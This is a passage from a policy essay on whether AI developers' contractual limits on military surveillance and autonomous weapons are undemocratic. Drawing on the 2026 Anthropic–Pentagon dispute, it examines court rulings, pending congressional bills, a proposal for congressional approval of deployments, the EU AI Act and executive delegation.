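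Anthropic is a poor example of what AFPI fears on both counts, because its two restrictions had been in the Pentagon's terms from the start and it could not switch off a deployed model. The Pentagon did depend on Claude, which was then the only model on its classified systems according to Just Security, and this gave Anthropic some leverage over the next contract. Abiri reports that the military kept using Claude in Iran after the ban because it was too deeply integrated to remove. But the record before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California includes Hegseth's remark that he "had many other vendors to choose from" and Trump's announcement that "We don't need it, we don't want it". Abiri's report and these remarks are compatible if Claude was hard to replace in a week but replaceable within a year or so. They are much harder to reconcile with the charge that Anthropic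 had seized control of military policy.

The judgement calls Luckey describes would give the company control over policy only if the company made them. Under the existing contract, the Pentagon's lawyers would have interpreted the terms first, and Anthropic could not see their work. Gantt doubts that a court would stop a president from using AI in military operations. This supports his view that the restrictions protect Americans poorly, but it weakens his view that they let the company dictate to the government. Luckey's worry would be serious if officers had to call the company for permission. Emil Michael understood Anthropic's December 2025 offer to require this.

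A restriction in a negotiated contract also needs the government's agreement. Rob Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who has long argued for more public oversight of AI, suggests that a far-sighted defence secretary might welcome such limits because they could restrain a less scrupulous successor. If so, the elected government has adopted the restriction itself, at least until it wants to renegotiate. Even Luckey told Axios that someone more tactful could probably have got terms equivalent to Anthropic's. Tact would be unlikely to make those terms acceptable if they amounted to giving up on democracy.

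Some critics object more to Anthropic's motives than to its power. Gantt contrasts Anthropic with an oil company that lobbies for its own profits, and argues that Anthropic supplants democracy more completely because it claims to act for everyone. Philosophers have had a similar debate about shoppers. Fink and Schubert, in *The Morality of Price/Quality and Ethical Consumerism*, discuss Waheed Hussain's view that people who shop to change how others behave must meet democratic requirements, while people who only compare price and quality need not. Stanford CDDRL's *Is Ethical Consumerism a Form of Vigilante Justice?* illustrates the worry behind this view by asking whether, if consumers may use their buying power to make companies treat animals better, they may also use it against pharmacies.

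If Hussain's distinction were applied to sellers, Anthropic's two restrictions would fall on different sides of it. Refusing to sell Claude for autonomous warfare because it makes mistakes is a judgement about quality, while refusing to sell it for mass surveillance because the law is out of date is an attempt to affect policy. Fink and Schubert consider Hussain's position incoherent, and it seems odd that a refusal with the same effect on the Pentagon could be a usurpation or not depending on Amodei's reasons. According to Hassoun, in *Consumption and Social Change*, Christiano asks instead whether ethical consumption equalises bargaining power. That seems a better test for developers too. A company negotiating with the Pentagon is rarely the stronger party, unless the Pentagon has no other supplier.

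### The other premises

The first premise is hard to deny, but it is about what the state may do, not who must help. Whether a state may execute prisoners is a public question, for example, but it doesn't follow that a drug company has to sell the state the drugs.

The second premise could mean that elected bodies have the final say on public questions or that they have the only say. Anthropic appears to accept that they have the final say. Gantt notes that when the government made the company disable its newest models in June 2026, the company asked for "a statutory process" for such limits. But a legislature can have the final say while companies and citizens follow their own rules until it acts. If elected bodies had the only say, every newspaper and hospital with a policy on cooperating with the police would be usurping their authority.

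Elected government also includes more than one body. Luckey speaks of "legislators and elected leaders" as though they agreed, but the President's appointees may want to ignore what Congress has decided. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) argues that the Pentagon's power to exclude risky suppliers "deserves serious respect", but that Congress, which granted the power, also set conditions on its use. An official who disregards those conditions overrides Congress as well as the developer.

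Premise 4 is true, and it may matter more as developers grow. The Internet Governance Project, a research group, thinks companies should nonetheless have a larger role in governing AI, because they understand their own systems and often notice the risks first. It would combine this with transparency, accountability and legal protection against retaliation. These are good reasons to listen to a developer, but they don't make it answerable to the public, and the people it does answer to may want something different. Gantt points out that Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in June 2026, and its new shareholders may not support a principle that loses it contracts.

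The public may also disagree with the company. The principles that Americans proposed in Anthropic's 2023 exercise overlapped with the company's own by roughly 50%. Abiri reads this as 50% divergence, though leaving a principle off a list does not necessarily mean rejecting it.

### Three acts called "override"

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion depends on what the government proposes to do. It might buy from someone else, compel the developer to supply the system without the restriction, or punish the developer for refusing. All three are overrides in the sense used here, and American officials did or threatened each of them in 2026.

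The government can make a developer's restriction irrelevant by buying elsewhere. Any dissatisfied customer may do that, so it hardly needs a theory of democracy to justify it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which ruled against the government on most points, called the Pentagon "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Wiblin also thinks it could be reasonable for a military to prefer suppliers without moral qualms about its operations. The government can also fix its terms in advance. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a paper on the shift towards downloadable models and national control of AI, describes planned procurement rules that would make AI vendors grant irrevocable rights for lawful government use. Such rules would address both AFPI's worry about embedded suppliers and Luckey's five sets of limits, and a company that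 disliked them could choose not to sell to the government.

Forcing developers to supply the government is harder to justify. Wiblin replies to Luckey that the phrase "believe in democracy" covers two ideas: that elected leaders should control the armed forces, and that private people should do whatever those leaders ask. A person can accept the first and reject the second, and Wiblin thinks freedom from being forced to work on projects one opposes is itself part of democracy. He associates the contrary view with China and North Korea, where the state claims "a right to make you offers you can't refuse".

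Wiblin is right that the two ideas are different, but compulsion is not always undemocratic. Democracies have conscripted soldiers and requisitioned ships, and many have also exempted conscientious objectors. A legislature could presumably oblige a sole supplier to provide something essential in an emergency, with compensation. The premises support that conclusion only if the need is serious, nobody else can meet it, and the law imposes a duty to supply. It also matters what the company has to do, since requiring it to hand over an existing model is less of an imposition than requiring its engineers to train a new one for a purpose they think is wrong.

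By these standards, Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act was weak, since he made it at the meeting where he also mentioned his many other vendors. Lawfare reports that by the end of that week the administration had apparently dropped the threat in favour of the designation and the ban. A milder form of compulsion survived in Hegseth's order, which stated that Anthropic would continue to serve the Pentagon for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. Requiring a company to keep supplying a dependent customer for a short period, on the old terms, is probably the easiest kind of compulsion to defend, because it protects people who relied on the product and then ends. It was unnecessary here, since Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the transition.

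The premises do not support punishing a refusal unless the developer had a duty to agree. If a legislature had required companies to sell AI to the army without restrictions, a fine for disobeying would be ordinary law enforcement, but no such law existed. Punishment also does not help the government decide anything, since it can already ignore the refusal and buy from someone else. It might frighten other developers into agreeing, but that would be compelling them without a law, which needs at least as much justification as compelling them openly. Luckey told Axios that he would have treated Anthropic more forcefully than the Pentagon did, but his argument about hidden judgement calls gives the Pentagon a reason only to change supplier.

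The government responds that the designation was a precaution, not a punishment. One way to check this is to ask whether a measure goes further than is needed to stop using the product. If the Pentagon doesn't want Claude in its weapons systems, it has to stop contractors from building Claude into them, so a bar on subcontracting can be part of buying elsewhere. But forbidding a contractor to use Claude in its civilian business does nothing to keep Claude out of a weapons system. The district court found that the statute before it allowed exclusion from certain national security systems but not a general boycott of this kind, and concluded that officials wanted to "make a public example" of the company. In September 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld a designation under another statute because weighing the risks of new technology was the Secretary's responsibility. A government could make the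 same argument about risk even if the supplier had accepted every lawful use.

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the day of the ban and, according to Axios, says the contract includes the same safeguards. Amodei disagreed, calling OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked memo to employees. If OpenAI is right, the Pentagon punished one company for terms that it accepted from another. If the safeguards are as empty as Amodei says, the Pentagon had found a supplier that gave it what it wanted, so it had even less need to punish the company that refused.

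### Thompson's argument from power

Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, likes Luckey's argument but makes a separate one that does not depend on valuing democracy. He starts from Amodei's remark in January 2026 that selling advanced chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Thompson argues that if AI is going to be that important, a company that insists on the final say over its use is building a power base that could rival the American military, and no state would tolerate that. In his view, either Anthropic accepts a subordinate position and leaves the decisions to Congress and the President, or the government destroys the company or removes Amodei. Thompson says he does not want Anthropic destroyed, and he thought Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with it went beyond the law.

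Thompson's prediction may well be correct, but Wiblin objects that Thompson slips from predicting what powerful governments do to telling people to accept it. The same reasoning would apply to a dictatorship, which has at least as much reason to dislike an independent power within its borders, and nobody would conclude that the dictatorship had a democratic mandate.

A better argument, close to Thompson's, is that a democracy has good reason to prevent anyone from holding power comparable to a nuclear arsenal outside public control. But this applies to every leading developer, however permissive its contracts are. If Anthropic deleted both restrictions, it would still own Claude and know how to train its successors. Wiblin observes that a government with this fear would look at the whole industry, ask Congress for new legislation and worry about designs leaking to China. It would not single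 out one company while offering its rivals looser terms.

Thompson also conceded in March 2026 that existing models did not yet rival the American military. Until they do, his argument is mostly a reason to prepare laws in advance, and he recommends new surveillance laws with stronger oversight.

### Refusing in order to protect democracy

Anthropic defends its surveillance restriction with a democratic argument of its own. The *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions* points out that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, which AI can piece together. The civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT (2026) made a similar case to the D.C. Circuit, describing how much data the Pentagon and other agencies collect and the dangers of applying AI to it.

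The philosophical argument behind this is strong, because a government can't very well cite its mandate to justify something that makes the mandate harder to withdraw. To replace a government, voters need to organise an opposition, talk to journalists and go to meetings without officials knowing who was there. A government that can cheaply map everyone's associations can find its opponents and discourage them long before an election. Elections might continue, but voters would have lost much of their power to take the mandate back.

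This fits autonomous weapons less well, since Anthropic's main objection to those was that Claude was unreliable. But such weapons could also damage democracy if a government used them at home. Claude's constitution compares the refusals it encourages to those of a soldier who will not fire on peaceful protesters. A government that can use force without soldiers' agreement has one less reason to fear that its orders will fail.

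Critics reply that this lets a company decide what threatens democracy. In most serious political disputes, some people sincerely believe that the other side does. One developer might refuse to help election offices that check voters' identity documents, because it thinks the checks keep poor people from voting, while another might refuse to help offices that don't check them, because it fears fraud. If sincerity were enough to give a company authority, both could obstruct elected governments, and policy would depend on which company had the better engineers. Gantt thinks Anthropic's restrictions are correct but "not Anthropic's to draw". Thompson is also uneasy about AI surveillance, but expects that entrusting such decisions to an unelected executive would lead to something more despotic. Anthropic's protection also has gaps. Abiri notes that the constitution tells Claude not to help concentrate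 power illegitimately, even at Anthropic's own request, but need not apply to the models that Anthropic supplies to the military.

The critics are right that a company gains no authority over other people by believing it defends democracy, but it needs none to decline a contract. It has to decide whether to take part, and agreeing to all lawful uses is also a decision. In the election example, the two developers are a nuisance if the offices can buy elsewhere, but a danger if either is the only supplier. Hassoun argues that where institutions are unjust, people may pursue genuinely positive change by undemocratic means, within moral limits. This gives some support to a company with more market power, but the company would still be the one judging whether the institutions are unjust, which is what the critics object to.

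Anthropic's restriction on surveillance can be defended on narrower grounds. If the restriction is a mistake, Congress can authorise the surveillance next year and the government can build or buy another system. But mistaken surveillance may by then have weakened the people who would have voted to stop it. When it is unclear who is right, this is a reason to prefer the error that voters can still correct. The argument doesn't justify letting a developer resist a clear statute, and it doesn't extend to every policy that a company's executives consider undemocratic.

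### Whether private limits weaken the pressure for law

Even if Anthropic was entitled to refuse, its refusal might be bad for democracy in the long run. Gantt argues that when private limits replace public law, the people who might have demanded a law have less to gain from one. If a contract quietly stops an agency from using AI for surveillance, nobody protests and no legislator holds a hearing. Americans then rely on a protection that a new chief executive or board could quietly remove. Gantt's evidence is that Anthropic has already loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for when a model is too dangerous to release. The company's Jared Kaplan said it made little sense to keep unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

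Experiments support the general effect. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested how voters, activists and government officials reacted to companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation. In one example described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2019), the researchers asked people whether they supported strict rules, such as a ban on plastic food packaging. They then described companies that had promised to use 30% or 70% recycled plastic, with either half or all of the industry taking part, and asked again. The number of companies taking part mattered more than how much they promised.

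These experiments were about companies limiting their own pollution, so they may not carry over to a company limiting its government. If they do, Anthropic's lone refusal should have had little effect, while the joint refusal that Just Security wanted could have had a large one. As Gantt acknowledges, though, the dispute became a public spectacle. Private action might also increase demand for law. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, set out the rival hypothesis that once companies adopt a practice, such as selling cage-free eggs, people might come to regard it as normal and then want the law to require it of everyone.

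Gantt also argues from history. In the 1970s, the Church Committee, a Senate investigation, exposed widespread domestic spying by the CIA and the FBI. The public was outraged, and Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 1978. Gantt concludes that an illusion of protection is more dangerous than a visible lack of it. But the people the agencies spied on were harmed before Congress acted, and a company that removed its restriction to encourage legislation would be asking others to bear the harm next time. It could keep up the pressure for a law with less harm by publishing the restriction with an expiry date, so that anyone who wanted it to last would have to ask Congress to legislate.

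## Legislatures: statutes, silence and pending bills

A week before Anthropic's deadline, some observers were already arguing that neither side should set the rules. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, accepts in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* (2026) that a company may choose its customers and that the military must control its own tools. Nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the Pentagon a fighter jet and then decide which missions it could fly. He objects to the bargaining itself, because a defence secretary and a chief executive were fixing the terms with no public input and no guarantee that they would last.

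Rozenshtein admits that the Trump administration's behaviour makes it easy to side with Anthropic, so he asks readers to picture a more ordinary administration in 2029. He thinks that administration should be free to drop xAI if the company refused to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. Anthropic's restrictions also look less obviously right in that setting, because intelligence agencies might need AI to find real threats in public information, and autonomous weapons might sometimes spare both civilians and soldiers. Reasonable people disagree about such restrictions, and Rozenshtein thinks Congress should decide. He also argues that if Anthropic refuses, the government will get what it wants from another company, whereas a statute would still apply after a change of supplier or president. ITIF's *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (2026) summarises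 a similar argument by Daniel Castro, who also wants the Pentagon to set out a doctrine on human control, auditing and accountability.

### Why a statute usually has the strongest mandate

Voters elect legislators directly, and a legislature, unlike a cabinet, includes the side that lost the last election. Opponents can propose amendments and make the majority give its reasons. Waldron's argument from equal standing fits legislatures particularly well, because even people on the losing side of a vote were represented in the debate. The votes are also on record, so a voter who dislikes the result can find out who was responsible. By contrast, Amodei and Michael negotiated by email, and the public learned the details only because the talks collapsed.

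A statute is also general. A ban on AI surveillance would bind every agency it named, whichever model the agency used, while Anthropic's restriction covers only Claude. Generality protects companies too. The US Constitution forbids bills of attainder, laws that punish a named person or group without a trial, so Congress might have had trouble punishing Anthropic by name. A later majority can repeal a statute through the same steps used to pass it. That gives opponents time to organise, whereas a new chief executive could delete a usage policy in an afternoon.

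Critics usually complain that legislatures represent people unequally, listen too much to industry and act too slowly. Wyoming and California each have two US senators, though the 2020 census counted 577,000 people in Wyoming and 39.5 million in California. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, so 41 senators can block them, and those 41 may come from states with only about 11% of the population. This inequality does little to weaken the mandate of a statute that passes, because a bill that gets through the House, the Senate and the president usually has support from very different constituencies. It matters more when a bill fails, because senators representing a small minority of the population may have blocked it.

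Regulatory capture is harder to excuse. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a confidential draft that Anthropic gave to lawmakers. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Developers could pay their own evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results. Anthropic calls these sensible policies that it has advocated openly since June, and legislators do need technical help. But the draft would limit the power of a government that had made Anthropic disable its newest models that same month. Anyone who objects to a developer's influence over one contract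 should worry at least as much about its influence over a statute, which would also bind its competitors.

Congress has been slow. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Even if Congress moved faster, it might struggle to write rules that fit military AI. Uren (2026), in *Is Claude Too Woke For War?*, says a military model will need training in military values to replace Claude's constitution, and expects the result to be subtler than any black-and-white law. Uren would still legislate a few firm rules, but wants Congress to act partly as a mentor and to be able to see how the Pentagon and its suppliers develop and use their models.

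### When no statute covers a use

Legislatures are slow, so many uses of AI are lawful only because no statute forbids them. The mandate the executive can claim for such a use depends on why there is no statute. If legislators debated a ban and voted it down, the executive can fairly cite the vote as a decision to allow the use. If they gave an agency broad powers and expected it to work out the details, the agency has a delegated mandate, though one further removed from the voters. If they never considered the matter, the executive has at most the free mandate that any elected government has in new conditions, which comes with a duty to explain itself.

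The bulk purchase of personal data doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 stops phone and internet companies from freely handing customers' records to the government, but it does not cover data brokers, who collect much of the same information from phone apps. The Act predates that trade, so at first the gap reflected only the law's age. Legislators later noticed it, and in April 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act by 219 votes to 199. The bill would have barred intelligence and law enforcement agencies from buying records they would otherwise need a court order to get. The Senate did not vote on it, and it lapsed when that Congress ended.

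Congress considered the purchases but neither approved nor disapproved of them. The only chamber to vote on the bill voted to stop them, but one chamber can't make law, and the Senate might have rejected the bill. The purchases remained lawful because they had been lawful before.

AI then changes what the agencies can do with the data. In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, O'Keefe (2026) imagines a system that combines purchased data with open websites, intelligence, public camera footage and forms already filed with the government, such as mortgage applications. The system looks for possible crimes, obtains warrants for more information and recommends whom to prosecute. Although the government collected all of this data lawfully, a malicious government could use the system to search for offences by its opponents and ignore those of its friends. Defendants rarely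 succeed in proving that a prosecution was selective.

The members who voted in 2024 were deciding whether an agency should need a court order to buy records, not whether it could run a system like this one. A town's decision to let police officers watch the street is not a vote for a camera facing every front door. Rozenshtein, like Anthropic, thinks AI has widened what the word "lawful" covers.

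Legislative inaction is decent evidence of consent only when legislators know about a practice and have a realistic chance to stop it. Congress may fund an agency every year knowing that it buys data, but a member who dislikes the purchases would have to vote against the agency's whole budget to object. Secret briefings to a committee don't help much, since they inform a few legislators while leaving voters with nothing to judge.

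A bill to restrict a president's practice often has a poor chance of becoming law, because it needs either the president's signature or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. A president with 34 loyal senators can therefore keep a power that Congress never granted, even if everyone else in Congress wants it gone. In such a case, the lack of a statute is very little evidence of what the public's representatives think, since the veto can explain it.

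American constitutional law does not settle what congressional inaction means. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to avert a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled against the seizure. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president whose power Congress has neither granted nor denied acts in a "zone of twilight", where Congress's inertia may in practice invite the president to act alone. Truman's position was weaker than that, because Congress had considered giving presidents this power in 1947 and declined. On data purchases, Congress instead failed to enact a prohibition, so the steel case offers only limited guidance.

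In 1979, an English judge rejected James Malone's complaint that the police had arranged to tap his telephone, largely because no law made tapping unlawful. The European Court of Human Rights disagreed in 1984, holding that the law had to set out with reasonable clarity when the authorities could intercept calls, and Parliament passed a statute on interception the next year. The European court's view seems better for surveillance, because the freedom to do whatever the law doesn't forbid protects private people from the state, while giving the police that freedom gives them power over other people.

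Legislatures can also decide in advance what will happen if they do not act. Rosenberg (2026) reports in *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown* that one of the government's warrantless surveillance authorities expired in June 2026 and that senators were considering its renewal in December. Because Congress had given that authority an end date, those who wanted to keep it had to find a majority.

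### Emil Michael's appeal to Congress

Michael, the under secretary who led the Pentagon's side of the talks, called Anthropic's position undemocratic. Uren quotes him as saying that Congress writes bills, the president signs them and agencies comply, so the Pentagon would not let one supplier impose rules "above and beyond what Congress has passed".

If nobody may add to what Congress has passed, then neither may the Pentagon, which routinely does. Its Directive 3000.09, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, is a policy on autonomous weapons that the department wrote itself. Hegseth's memorandum requiring all-lawful-uses clauses was another new policy. Michael could reply that Congress delegates the running of the armed forces to the Pentagon and delegates nothing to Anthropic. That is a good reply, but officials then have to show that the delegation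 covers the use they want, and they have to obey its conditions. By Michael's own standard, a designation that went beyond the statute, as the district court found one of the designations did, would be at least as undemocratic as a restrictive contract.

By his argument, the Pentagon is also free to conduct AI surveillance with purchased data because no statute forbids it, but Anthropic is not free to refuse because no statute tells companies to refuse. A private seller is ordinarily presumed free to refuse unless a statute says otherwise. Congress has not required companies to sell AI without conditions, and for decades federal purchasing rules had agencies buy commercial software on the same licence terms as the public, as long as those terms fitted federal law and the government's needs.

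Michael's argument is stronger if Congress has decided the question. Suppose it authorised a surveillance programme after a full debate, with safeguards, and every developer still refused to help. Anthropic could no longer complain that the law had failed to keep up. It would be refusing because it disagreed with the result, which is much closer to what a conscientious objector does.

### Approval before deployment

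Cullen O'Keefe, of the Institute for Law & AI, proposes requiring the executive to get Congress's approval before using AI for certain government functions. Congress would list these "Protected Use Cases", such as criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments, and prohibit AI in all of them by default. It would exempt testing, and probably also narrow AI systems that don't threaten to displace large numbers of officials. To use any other system for these functions, the president would send Congress a detailed proposal covering the system, its test results, its safeguards, who could use it and for what, and which later changes would need no further approval. Congress could amend the proposal and would then vote on it as an ordinary bill. If enacted, the bill would permit only that deployment.

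The proposal is modeled on Senate confirmation of senior officials. O'Keefe argues that a president's staff are a check, since soldiers and civil servants have their own consciences and can go to prison for obeying illegal orders. AI systems might have neither restraint. If a few of them did most of a department's work, their design would matter at least as much as who headed it. He also thinks Congress can judge one system more easily than it can write rules for all of them. Congress could not usefully define good character in an AI model by statute, but it can examine how a particular model behaves in a hearing, much as the Senate examines a nominee's record.

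O'Keefe's scheme deals directly with the problem of silence, because if Congress does not act, permission is refused. At present a president can protect an unforeseen power by vetoing a bill to restrict it, but under the default ban a majority in either chamber could withhold permission. Federal employees who wilfully broke the ban, and suppliers who wilfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties. A developer that refused to take part in an unapproved surveillance programme would then be obeying Congress.

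O'Keefe acknowledges the objection that Congress is unpopular, gridlocked and short of technical knowledge. He proposes a Congressional AI Research Office with separate staff for the majority and the minority, some of them cleared to examine classified systems, but concedes that this is unlikely to wake Congress from its "current slumber". Other difficulties seem at least as serious. The 41 senators who can block a bill could keep a good system from investigators for years, and a party might approve systems for its own president and then refuse them to the next. O'Keefe suggests that Congress could allow maintenance and security updates in advance, but replacing the underlying model would be harder to deal with, because it happens often and can change how everything else behaves. The Justice Department, which answers to the president, would also have to prosecute the president's own staff.

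The scheme would also do little about autonomous weapons abroad, which are half of the Anthropic dispute. O'Keefe's candidate uses are mostly domestic, so they would cover only the other half, the surveillance of Americans.

### The 2026 bills on military AI

Senators have written several bills that address weapons. The table is based on Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), which compares six of them.

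| Sponsor | Bill | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Coons and Reed | Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act | Testing and certification of autonomous weapons; categories based on how much human judgement a system needs |
| Schiff | Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act | An accountable commander for each engagement or class of engagements; tests with civilians realistically present |
| Slotkin | AI Guardrails Act | Bans on AI in nuclear launch decisions, on some domestic surveillance, and on autonomous killing without appropriate human judgement |
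| Gillibrand | Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Audits and records for high-consequence uses; people review uncertain outputs |
| Kelly | Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act | Design and training that keep commanders in control; records of targeting decisions |
| Kelly and Cotton | Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act | A study of how AI affects troops' skills and performance |

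Slotkin's bill would let the Secretary of Defense waive the ban on autonomous killing in extraordinary circumstances, if the system made no more errors than a human operator would. Coons and Reed would exempt some closely supervised weapons that the Secretary considers safer than the alternatives, provided that Congress receives notice and does not object. Silence from Congress would therefore count as consent, which is the reverse of O'Keefe's default.

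None of the six is law. Their best chance of passing is through the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy bill that Congress passes every year. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee put much of the Coons–Reed text into its draft, with Republican support. The draft would require that people be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and that the system keep records of how it selected targets. It would also write into law a ban on AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Just Security reports that the draft contains the same three bans as Slotkin's bill, without her waiver. The House version is looser. One section, from Representative Sara Jacobs, would require the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 with rules on human responsibility, testing and intervention. Congress would be leaving the details to the executive deliberately and in public, which gives the executive a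 much better mandate than a gap in the law that nobody noticed.

The Senate draft would not turn Anthropic's restrictions into law unchanged. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The article also found the draft's protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in other Democratic bills. Anthropic's contract was therefore probably stricter on weapons than the Senate's law would be. On surveillance the two may be closer, depending on which activities the final text covers. Any use Congress forbids would automatically fall outside every all-lawful-uses clause, and the ban would apply to OpenAI's and xAI's models as well as Anthropic's.

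The defence bill has been delayed this year for reasons that have little to do with AI. In July, Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version in protest at the war in Iran. The House passed its own on July 22 by 216 votes to 212. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that the rule for that vote also attached a bill on voters' identity documents. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House's bill with the Senate committee's draft. The bill had not passed by December 3. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that the Senate's Republican leader hoped to combine it with a stopgap budget and a farm bill. Any bill Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027 lapses, and its sponsors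 will have to start again.

If the AI rules pass this way, they will have a weaker mandate than the ideal statute. Voters can tell almost nothing about a senator's view of autonomous weapons from a vote for a package of defence, farming and emergency funding, so they can't hold the senator to it. Some of the members voting will be people the electorate replaced in November. Still, the rules have three advantages that Hegseth's January memorandum lacked: the text has been public since the summer, both parties on the committee accepted it, and the new Congress can change it.

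### Would the frontier-AI bills bind the government?

Congress also has three broader proposals for regulating the most capable models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft that followed an outline in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. SAFE would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended harm to third parties, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

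None of the provisions that Hashim and colleagues describe would limit how an agency uses a model. The duties fall on developers, as they did in the original FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the act scaled its requirements to the developer's size. The Pentagon could comply with all three provisions and still use Claude, or a rival model whose developer permits more uses, to analyse purchased data about Americans.

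The bills might even give the executive more leverage in a dispute like Anthropic's. The president can fire the Commerce Secretary, and an official with the power to halt a model for safety reasons could threaten to use it during a contract negotiation. Somebody has to be able to stop a dangerous model, so this risk doesn't justify rejecting the bills, but it is a reason to define the grounds for a halt tightly and to pass limits on the government's own use of AI alongside them.

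### What the European Union has forbidden

Legislatures can ban uses of AI directly, including some by governments, as the European Union did in its AI Act. The European Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and the member states' governments agreed to it in the Council. Article 5 forbids AI that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm. It also forbids social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, predicting solely from a personality profile that someone will commit a crime, and building face-recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, and nobody may use biometric data to deduce a person's race, politics or sexual orientation. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €35 million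 or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapping victim, preventing an imminent terrorist attack or locating a suspect in a serious crime. Even then, they normally need prior approval from a court or an independent authority, and their country must have passed a law allowing it. As in O'Keefe's scheme, the use is unlawful until a legislature permits it.

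The AI Act's newest prohibition covers "nudification" apps, which make fake nude or sexual images of real people without their consent, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. It began to apply on December 2, 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The Act's first bans took effect in February 2025, almost four years after the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. The amendment that added the nudification ban took about a year from proposal to application, so a legislature can evidently extend a statute much faster than it can write one.

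However, the Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. An army could therefore buy autonomous weapons, and a spy agency could analyse purchased location data, without breaching Article 5. If a police force used the spy agency's system for ordinary crime, the Act would apply again. Legislators plainly considered these uses, unlike those who passed a statute in 1986, but left them to national governments and parliaments. A defence minister who wants autonomous weapons therefore can't cite the exclusion as approval of them.

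## Executive agencies: delegated power and the all-lawful-uses clause

When no statute covers a use of AI, a defence secretary can still cite the president's election as a democratic mandate. President Trump gave the fullest version of this argument in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026), which sets AI policy for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. He attributed the public's trust in the military to "an unbroken chain of command and accountability" that runs from the democratic process through civilian and military leaders to the people who carry out the mission.

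The chain is real, and no developer has anything like it. But it is long, and voters lose some control at every link.

### From the voters to the contracting officer

When voters delegate power to a president, they cannot choose policies one at a time. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, so a careful reader could have expected Trump to regulate AI lightly. The platform did not mention buying Americans' location records or what conditions a supplier may attach to military work.

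The president then appoints an unelected secretary of defense, whom the Senate must confirm. It confirmed Hegseth in January 2025 after the vice president broke a 50–50 tie. Once confirmed, a secretary answers to the president, who can dismiss one at will.

The public sees little of what happens below the secretary. Contracting officers sign agreements for the government, but Hegseth's January memorandum prescribed the key term for every AI contract, so they have no discretion over that term. A contract's text may also be secret. If the Pentagon gets a model through another company, as it got Claude through Palantir, some of the terms will be in a contract between that company and the developer, which no official signed.

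Voters have to hold officials accountable through the same chain of delegation. A voter who objects to a contract must learn that it exists, trace it to the secretary and hold the president responsible. Voters have little means of doing that last part in a president's second term, because the Constitution bars the president from running again. They can punish the president's party, but that is a weaker threat.

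### What a presidential election authorises

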